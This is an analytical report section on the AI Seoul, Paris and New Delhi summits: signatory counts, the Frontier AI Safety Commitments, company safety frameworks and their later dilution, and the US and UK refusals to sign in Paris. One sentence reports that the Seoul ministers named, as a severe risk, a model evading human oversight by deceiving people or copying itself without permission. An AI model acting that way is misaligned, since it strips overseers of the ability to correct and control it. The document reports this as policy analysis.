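Governments agreed on three texts in Seoul. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces them in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU endorsed the first two, the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the third, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Comparing those 27 countries with the participant list, and adding the Bletchley governments that neither attended nor signed, gives four groups.

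| | Signed the ministerial statement | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| On the participant list | 19 countries | China |
| Not on the list | Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria | Brazil, Ireland |

The Seoul statement opens in the name of "the Ministers" of all 27 countries and refers to "the discussion at the AI Seoul Summit Minister's Session". Eight of those governments are not on any list of those who attended that discussion. Their officials presumably approved the wording through diplomatic channels, as officials had done before Bletchley. New Zealand signed the Seoul statement before it joined the Bletchley Declaration, and Mexico was on neither summit's participant list.

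Signatures are therefore a poor measure of attendance. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 countries as signatories and the Seoul statement had 27, although eight fewer governments took part in Seoul. Some reports counted signatories as attendees. The Asia Pacific Foundation, for example, wrote that officials from 28 countries held discussions at the summit, but 28 is the number of signatories with the EU counted as a country.

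The Netherlands declined to attend but agreed to a text more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, so its absence is weak evidence that it had lost interest in the project. Brazil, which neither attended nor signed, is harder to interpret. The clash with a G20 meeting explains its absence better than its missing signature, since eight other governments signed without attending.

### Whether China attended

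China was the only government on the participant list that did not sign, and published accounts conflict on whether it attended. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation, a Chinese government official "did not attend, nor sign the Seoul Declaration", but Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements.

The official records show that a Chinese official attended the ministers' session. Two days earlier, Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, reported that Beijing had confirmed a "ranking official" for it. Japan's ministry and The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* later listed China among the governments present. The UK government's closing-day press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, stated that China took part in person and that its representatives included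 people from government.

China did not sign the ministerial statement, according to the lists of signatories published by Britain, Australia and Japan. All three lists have the same 27 countries.

The foundation's statement that no official attended is true of the leaders' session, which is probably what it was describing. Its claim about the ministerial statement is wrong. It may have confused the Chinese government with Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that signed the separate company commitments. The participant lists name governments, not people, so they do not show how senior China's official was.

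South Korea explained why the hosts had left China out of the leaders' session. An official in the presidential office said that they had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the previous year's summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. China had attended that summit, so the official presumably meant the smaller group that met on Bletchley's second day. If so, the hosts mainly consulted governments that had met without China in 2023 about whom to invite in 2024.

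It is less clear why China did not sign the ministers' text. Britain welcomed "continued engagement" with China in its press release but gave no reason for the missing signature. Beijing may not have wanted to endorse a statement that built on priorities leaders had discussed the day before, in a meeting closed to China. It may also have objected to something in the wording, which went further than Bletchley's. Or the hosts may not have expected China to sign.

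Chinese participants could still discuss AI safety. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, used his speech at the ministers' session to call for international "red lines", meaning risks that no country should tolerate, and for testing in every major centre of AI development. He pointed out that at least one Chinese think tank and two laboratories with government backing were already running safety tests. The network of safety institutes that leaders had announced the day before did not include them.

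### What the leaders agreed and what the ministers agreed

The hosts invited the leaders of the G7, Australia and Singapore to the online session, along with the heads of the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that the invitation came from both hosts, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak. Those nine countries and South Korea are the ten behind the Seoul Declaration. The same ten, with the EU, had backed the statement on safety testing at Bletchley six months earlier, so the inner group had kept all its members.

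The leaders' texts suited a group of that kind. In them, the leaders supported the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for AI developers that began in the G7, and called for AI that would "protect and promote democratic values". That language would have been harder to agree on at a wider meeting that included China and Saudi Arabia. In the statement of intent, the leaders said they wanted their safety institutes to use compatible methods, and listed voluntary steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models and monitoring incidents.

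The ministers' text was in some ways more concrete than the leaders'. It named two abilities that could make a frontier model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. On this point they went further than governments had at Bletchley, which produced no such list or deadline. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had told Reuters in April that it would be difficult to go beyond the Bletchley agreement.

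At Bletchley, only the ten countries and the EU had accepted a role in outside testing. Six months later in Seoul, all 27 countries recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed on their territory. That added seventeen governments, which is some evidence that a large group can move towards what a smaller one has already agreed.

Signing required little of most of the seventeen countries, since only the United Arab Emirates was home to any of the companies on the Seoul participant list. A promise to encourage the testing of models built at home requires almost nothing of a country where nobody builds them, so it has little depth there by Downs and colleagues' definition. China, which has several leading developers, did not sign. We would expect this from Downs and colleagues' argument, but Beijing stated no reason, so it is only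 one ambiguous case.

Each host also promoted its own interests. South Korea makes a large share of the world's memory chips, and the statement encourages companies to use low-power AI chips and build efficient data centres. South Korea's science ministry presented this as the country's contribution to the text.

### Had interest collapsed?

Fast Company's article appeared in the week of the summit, before the meetings began, and argued that a united global movement for AI safety had "died before it even got started". Its main evidence was the guest list, and the two governments it named were Canada and the Netherlands. It also quoted academics who wanted action, including Carissa Véliz of Oxford, whose view was less certain than the headline. She thought "the jury's still out".

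CSIS, a Washington think tank, reached the opposite conclusion after the summit. It accepted that attendance and news coverage had fallen, but thought this natural for an event billed as a "mini summit". It pointed out that Japan, South Korea and Canada had joined Britain and the United States in announcing safety institutes, and that ten countries and the EU had agreed that their institutes should cooperate. But it saw "some merit" in the criticism that the extra topics had diluted what made the first summit unusual.

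The evidence favours CSIS's view that governments had not lost interest. Canada attended both sessions, the Dutch signed, and 25 of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration also signed the ministerial statement. Fast Company had assumed that governments that didn't travel to Seoul were unwilling to cooperate.

CSIS probably gave the summit too much credit, though. Japan had launched its safety institute in February, three months before Seoul, and Trudeau's government had already announced Canada's as part of a C$2.4 billion AI spending package. Governments were building these institutes anyway, and the summit gave them an occasion to link their work. Ima Bello, who represented the Future of Life Institute at the summits, made a narrower case for the series in Computer Weekly, calling it the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda and one of the few where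 the United States and China discussed it together. She also said that every participating government welcomed the interim scientific report.

### What sixteen companies promised

No government signed the most demanding text from Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies and research organisations agreed to the commitments at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

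Each company promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks. The company would first assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release. It would then set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples. Next, it would describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard was good enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

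Companies also committed to assigning responsibility internally for this work, reporting publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explaining what part governments, academics and others played in assessing the risks. They could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or would increase risk, but were still expected to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They could change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why.

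The pledge required more change from some companies than from others. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, before Bletchley, so it did not have to change anything to meet the promise to publish one. A company with no framework and no plans for one took on new work and a public standard that others could judge it by. Refusing to release a finished model, however, would be expensive for any company.

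Attendance predicted company signatures no better than it predicted government ones. Of the sixteen companies that signed, fourteen were on the summit's participant list and two, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, were not. Tencent, the only Chinese company on the list, did not sign, and neither did two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. LG and SK Telecom had less at stake than Tencent, which was developing large general-purpose models for a huge domestic market.

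A second company text, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, is easy to confuse with the first. Fourteen companies, including Samsung, Naver, Kakao, Google and Microsoft, announced it at a forum South Korea held alongside the ministers' session. They promised to develop AI responsibly, sustainably and for everyone's benefit, but the pledge set no thresholds or deadline.

Davies thought any voluntary system gave companies "all the leverage, because they can simply decide to walk away". He contrasted AI with medicines, where a regulator can keep a product off the market and manufacturers do not write the rules.

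### Which companies published a framework

More organisations joined before the deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additions up to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts four late joiners in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what all twenty organisations had published by March 2025.

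| | Published a safety framework | Published something narrower | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sixteen | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Four later joiners | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Later sources disagree about the number of defaulters because they differ on whether these documents meet the pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the twenty signatories, including IBM and Samsung, failed to publish a framework, while others say six. The six include all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax.

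A stricter test by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave a worse result. The group checked the first sixteen companies against every part of the pledge and found that ten had fallen short in public, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something by then. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

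Most signatories kept their most visible promise, to publish a plan, close to the deadline and with no penalty for failing. A pure sceptic about voluntary pledges would have expected fewer to do so. Nearly all the large American companies complied, and those that didn't publish were mostly smaller developers. But counting published plans does not distinguish detailed ones from vague ones.

### What the frameworks contain

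In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the content of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas and another did the fourth. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

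Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices and AI companies have had a few years. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so at least one competitor has already written down much of what is missing.

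In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the text specified that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. Stelling and colleagues found that companies scored lowest on defining how much risk they would accept, with every company below 25 per cent. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

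The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a thin document would score below a careless one with a good document. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and anyone can check their reasoning for each score, but SaferAI's involvement is still a reason to put less weight on G42's position.

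xAI shows how a published commitment can fail in practice. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 it released a model, Grok 4, whose abilities in cyberattacks exceeded those thresholds, and it did so without the report on test results that it had committed to share. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained the thresholds.

### Which promises lasted

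By the summer of 2026, the companies with the best frameworks had also weakened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the changes appear in the companies' own documents.

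Anthropic's policy is the clearest case. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions. The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds has no exception for what rivals are doing, so a promise to pause that depends on rivals is weaker. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they publicly explain why. But that permission covers how a company meets the commitments, and it is much harder to read it as permission to drop the most important one.

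This kind of retreat is unsurprising under Downs and colleagues' model. Holding back an AI model while a competitor releases one puts a company at a disadvantage, and the Seoul commitments don't penalize a company that releases its model anyway. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Most of the companies that had previously published no framework still had none. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had none more than two years after signing the commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, also had none, but they had never agreed to the commitments.

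Companies kept publishing longer and more detailed frameworks, and legal requirements are a likely reason. The Future of Life Institute links the latest updates to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear.

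## Paris, February 2025: the United States and Britain attend but do not sign

The AI Action Summit, chaired by France and India, opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Companies had promised to present their safety frameworks there, but safety was no longer the main subject. Five working groups prepared the summit, on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The group on trust handled the risks that had dominated the agenda at Bletchley, along with disinformation, cybersecurity and discrimination.

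India helped prepare the summit. It sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the one on governance, according to AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by that group's two chairs, Singh and Verdier, lists 29 states as members, about as many governments as attended the Bletchley summit. The group also included six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups.

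### Who could come

French officials expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand representatives of companies and civil society. The summit's final statement refers to participants from "over 100 countries", while Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that Australia had joined more than 90 other countries. These figures can all be right, because the statement's total includes researchers, companies and campaigners as well as governments. More than 90 is the safer figure for governments alone.

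The number of leaders is less certain. CSIS counted several dozen heads of state. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) describes a group photograph of leaders and "high-level representatives" from more than 30 countries, which suggests that fewer than about 30 heads of state or government attended, unless some missed the photograph.

The summit was still invitation-only. The organisers called their approach inclusive and said they had chosen people who were committed to the summit's aims and wanted to take part in the discussions. This test was much looser than Britain's, but it favoured people who already supported the host's agenda.

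Access also narrowed as the week went on. Anyone could attend the cultural events on the weekend of 8 and 9 February. On the 10th, invited guests attended talks and round tables at the Grand Palais, and that evening President Emmanuel Macron gave a dinner for other leaders and a few prominent figures in AI. The leaders held their own session on the 11th, with senior guests from business, civil society and international organisations.

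Many more people took part beforehand. The working groups had over 700 members according to the press kit, or over 800 according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). More than 500 organisations attended five meetings for civil society, and a public consultation drew several thousand contributions. Britain had also consulted outsiders before Bletchley, but on a far smaller scale.

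### The organisers' case for a broad summit

France argued that most of the world had no part in governing AI. Only seven countries, France among them, took part in all the main international initiatives, and 119 took part in none. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, wrote that people consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design. The organisers also worried that a few private companies controlled the market, and that the sector's energy needs would grow tenfold between 2023 and 2026. They promised that "no subject will be avoided", including the safety of models.

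This is a good argument for inviting more governments but a weaker one for giving safety less time, since India, Kenya and Brazil had all agreed at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and a larger group could have discussed the same risks. France also had commercial reasons for the change. Its press kit promotes French start-ups and low-carbon electricity, and by the end of the summit France had announced more than €109 billion in investment. CSIS thought the size of the meeting made consensus much harder but helped France attract that money.

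### What the signatories agreed

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025) lists six priorities, among them narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They also reaffirmed plans for the UN dialogue and scientific panel. A week earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that France planned no binding mechanism.

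In the short paragraph on safety, signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep working on risks to the integrity of information. They did not repeat Bletchley's language on catastrophic harm, and they left out thresholds for severe risk, although 27 countries had said in Seoul that they hoped to develop proposals on these before Paris.

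The most practical item was a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, with shared data, computing power and technical help. France had hoped to raise €2.5 billion over five years for a foundation of this kind. Nine countries joined the platform as founders: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. As at Bletchley, a small group took on more than the rest. This group, however, included three African countries and did not include Britain or the United States, which had started the series' work on testing.

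### Counting the signatories

Published counts of the Paris statement's signatories range from 58 to 64. Part of the confusion began with the Élysée's first list, dated 11 February, which has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. The other 15 entries are organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

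The French text, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), carries the same date and has a corrected list. The list omits the second entry for Estonia, adds Cambodia and drops all the organisations except the European Union and the African Union Commission, leaving 58 countries and two regional bodies. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60 entries.

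The number of signatories then grew. The Élysée had told reporters that more countries might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A day later, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed a count of 61 countries to the Élysée. Climate Action gives 63 signatories, counting 61 countries and the two regional bodies, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64.

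| Published total | Countries | EU and African Union Commission | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 58 | Not counted | The Élysée's corrected list, or its first list with Estonia counted twice |
| 60 | 58 | Counted | Every entry on the corrected list |
| 61 | 61 | Not counted | Three late signatures |
| 63 | 61 | Counted | The same three late signatures |
| 64 | Perhaps 62 | Counted | One more signature, or a mistake |

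Some reports confused the number of countries with the total that includes regional bodies. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, but the corrected list has 60 entries only because it includes two regional bodies. CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", although 61 appears to be the number of countries alone. The best figure for comparison with other summits is 58 countries on 11 February 2025, because the Élysée's list names each one.

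Although that list has 58 countries, 33 of them are European, even without counting Armenia. All 27 EU members are on it, and they account for 21 of the 36 countries that were not original Bletchley signatories. Between Bletchley and Paris, Africa went from three signatories to seven and Latin America from two to four, while India remained the only one from South Asia.

By the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit, all 27 EU members had voted for the EU to endorse the statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Their signatures are therefore closer to one collective decision than to 27 separate ones.

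If more than 90 governments attended and about 60 signed, some 30 attended without signing. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the 58 signatories. The American and British refusals were unusual more for who refused and how much attention they drew than for the refusal itself.

### Britain's reasons

Britain gave a vague reason at first. On 11 February a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told journalists that discussions were continuing and that Britain would "only ever sign up" to initiatives in its national interest, Reuters reported. By late afternoon Downing Street was more specific. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to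 address "harder questions around national security".

Lord Vallance, a minister, then gave this explanation in a written answer to Parliament on 26 February, and a fellow minister repeated it almost word for word in a signed letter that July (Twycross, 2025). Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, added in a written answer of 7 March that Britain had worked hard for a text that balanced opportunity with security, but could not agree to every part of the result. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce.

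None of these answers identifies a sentence that Britain wanted to change. On the day of the refusal, Clark had said only that there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with", according to Figueiredo and Hersey (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government objected to.

The text partly supports Britain's complaints. On governance, the signatories called for dialogue and "a global reflection" but did not settle who should do what. On security, a footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. This is a weak reason for refusing to sign, because the footnote describes the limit as the practice of earlier summits, whose texts Britain had helped to write. The statement also omits the Seoul ministers' warning that AI help with chemical and biological weapons could pose a severe risk, which is better evidence for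 Britain's complaint.

### Washington's reasons

The American government did not explain on the day why it refused to sign, and Law Gazette later reported that it had declined to give its reasons. The closest thing to an official explanation is Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the leaders' session, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Vance told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias and authoritarian censorship, and that it should help workers instead of replacing them. He attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and argued that large companies often ask for safety regulation because it protects them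 from competitors. He also warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes.

None of the four points in Vance's speech was about the Paris statement. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI development, so he did not reject international cooperation outright. The speech shows why his government might dislike the text, but he did not say in it why the United States refused to sign.

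Accounts of specific American objections are second-hand. CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. LBC also mentioned reports of American concern about the wording. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, an academic commentary from the University of Oxford, explains that some might see the call for inclusive AI under international frameworks as the kind of "ideological bias" that Vance condemned.

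This is probably right. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" are both in the statement's title, and the Trump administration was campaigning against similar language at home. But it is an inference from the speech and unnamed sources, and no American document supports it.

### Did Britain follow the United States?

Many people suspected that Britain had refused to sign to please Washington, and Figueiredo and Hersey reported the speculation that day. The timing encouraged it, since Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Downing Street denied any link, saying "This isn't about the US."

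No document supports the suspicion, and some evidence counts against it. Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability, one of the subjects that reportedly put the Americans off. Britain also said it wanted more detail on governance, while the United States appears to have wanted less. Neither point rules the suspicion out, because a government that wanted to avoid embarrassing Washington could still have signed a minor agreement, and would have needed its own reason to give in public.

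| Explanation | Applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little clarity on governance and too little on security | Britain | Written answers to Parliament and a minister's signed letter |
| Dislike of regulation focused on safety | United States | Vance's speech, which does not give it as a reason for refusing |
| Wording on inclusion, diversity and the environment | United States | Press reports and outside commentary |
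| Wish to stay close to Washington | Britain | Speculation, which Downing Street denied |

If the two governments meant what they said or hinted, no simple redraft would have satisfied both. More detail on governance might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would have given the United States more to object to. A paragraph about threats from authoritarian states might have persuaded both to sign, but China might then have refused.

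The refusals also fit poorly with the theory that shallow agreements attract wide membership. The Paris text required less on frontier AI than the Seoul ministers' statement, which Britain and the United States had signed. In the models of Barrett and of Downs and colleagues, governments stay out or cheat because cooperating means giving up too much. Signing in Paris would have required almost no change in policy, so the obstacle was what signing would signal, or what the text left out. Both governments signed the New Delhi text a year later, which suggests that neither had given up on declarations altogether.

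### Who represented China and the United States

China sent a more senior official than it had to either earlier summit, as far as public records show. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, attended as President Xi Jinping's special representative. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) announced his visit on 7 February. Wu Zhaohui, who led the delegation to Bletchley, was a vice-minister and did not appear in the leaders' photograph there. Zhang spoke at the Paris summit, met Macron and appeared in the leaders' photograph.

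China also signed the statement, having agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but not to the ministers' text in Seoul. Its signature is weak evidence that Beijing had become more willing to accept limits on Chinese AI developers, because the Paris text required nothing of them. At a side event, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-foreign minister, argued that cooperation on AI safety should rise above geopolitics, according to CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

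The United States sent its vice-president to both summits, Kamala Harris to Bletchley and Vance to Paris, but signed only at Bletchley. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025* (Sanger, 2025) records that Vance listened to Macron and to India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, before he spoke. He then left before the next speaker, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

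Before the summit, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited three unnamed sources who said that Vance's delegation would not include technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute. Two of them said that the administration had cancelled trips by the institute's representatives and by other officials from the commerce and homeland security departments. The White House confirmed that two of its science and technology advisers, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, would attend.

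If the sources were right, the choice of staff was a better early sign of American priorities than Vance's rank. The institute had been central to the cooperation on testing that leaders agreed to in Seoul, so its absence from the delegation made further progress on that work in Paris unlikely.

### What safety researchers and companies made of it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. CSIS found that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed, because models had become much more capable since then but leaders preferred to talk about speeding up.

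Safety discussions continued at the side events, several of which dealt with frontier AI and the loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, spoke at many of them. He had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, which came out a week before the summit and grew out of scientific work that governments had backed at Bletchley. Researchers had more evidence to present than in 2023, but leaders gave them less attention.

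The companies used their time on stage to talk about innovation and show new products. The organisers had said the summit would take stock of existing voluntary commitments on safety, and many companies had published their frameworks by then. But according to CSIS, none presented its framework at the event.

Some supporters of a broader agenda were also disappointed. A participant wrote in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* that the summit had missed its chance to address the deep global inequalities that AI contributes to. This criticism is harder for the organisers to answer than the one about safety, because reducing inequality was one of their main reasons for widening the meeting.

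Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, so that governments could concentrate on existing international bodies and the planned UN panel. India, which was expected to host the next summit, went ahead with it.

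## New Delhi, February 2026: the largest meeting and the widest signature

India was the first host to open the summit itself to the public. The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and combined a meeting of governments with a trade exhibition, more than 500 sessions and a week of business deals. It had the highest attendance and the most signatories of any summit in the series, but many accounts misreported what those two totals included.

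### What the attendance figures count

The Free Press Journal (2026) reported that India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced "participation from 118 countries" at the inaugural ceremony on 19 February. A later official figure was lower, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations, according to The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). Both figures may be right, because a country can take part through its companies or researchers without sending a delegation.

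Published counts of heads of state and government range only from 20 to 22, but the number of ministers is less certain. On the opening day, UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI* (2026) reported that organisers expected more than 60. DGA Group, a consultancy, still gave 60 after the event. But News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026) reported that on 20 February Vaishnaw counted 45 ministerial delegations. The figure of 60 began as a forecast, but it could still be correct because some delegations may have included more than one minister.

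Estimates of the crowd differ by a factor of two. DGA Group reported 300,000 registered delegates. Vaishnaw claimed more than 500,000 visitors to the exhibition with a day still to go, and the final official figure was about 600,000 people in person. *Shaastra*, a magazine from IIT Madras, called the 500,000 "footfalls", which usually means entries. Someone who registered once and came on two days would count as one registration and two entries, so 300,000 and 600,000 are compatible, though no organiser has explained the difference this way.

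| Figure | What it probably counts | Comparable with earlier summits |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Countries that sent delegations | Yes, roughly |
| 118 | Countries with participants of any kind | No |
| 20 to 22 | Heads of state or government | Yes |
| 45 | Ministerial delegations | Yes, roughly |
| 300,000 | Registrations | No |
| 500,000 | Visits to the exhibition by 20 February | No |
| 600,000 | Visits over the whole event | No |
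| 900,000 | Online views | No |

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares the 600,000 in New Delhi with just over 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The comparison is between members of the public at an exhibition and invited guests at a conference. The number of governments grew much less, from more than 90 in Paris to more than 100 in New Delhi.

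### From 88 endorsements to 92

Vaishnaw wanted a long list of signatories. On 20 February he told reporters that more than 70 had signed, compared this with "about 60" in Paris, and said he expected more because India had extended the summit by a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026). Common Dreams quoted him as saying that there was already "huge consensus" on the text and that "we are just trying to maximize the number".

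The first full count of signatories, on 21 February, was 88, which Vaishnaw divided into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also counted 91 on 25 February. The list now published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 signatories, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and IFAD.

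An earlier copy of the list, in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 entries. It includes Bangladesh but not Colombia, Costa Rica or Guatemala, so Bangladesh joined before those three. Colombia, which IANS did not mention, appears to have joined last.

| Date in 2026 | Total | Countries | Organisations | New since the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
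| 21 February | 88 | 86 | 2 | First full total |
| Between 21 and 24 February | 89 | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 91 | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica and Guatemala |
| By 2 March | 92 | 90 | 2 | Colombia |

Most of the conflicting totals in other accounts come from different days in this sequence, but one comes from a misreading. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, gives 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice. The figure of 86 is the right one to compare with the 58 countries on the French list of 11 February 2025, because each dates from the end of its summit.

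The extra signatures came almost entirely from outside Europe. The final list includes 36 European countries, only three more than the 58-country Paris list did. Africa went from seven signatories to twelve, Latin America from four to ten, and South Asia from one to six. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran, Israel and the United States. Of the original Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing.

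### What the signatories agreed to

Governments had settled the wording before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated to EU members on 10 February. The draft matches the final text except for small corrections and blanks for the number and names of the signatories. India used the extra day to collect endorsements for the finished document.

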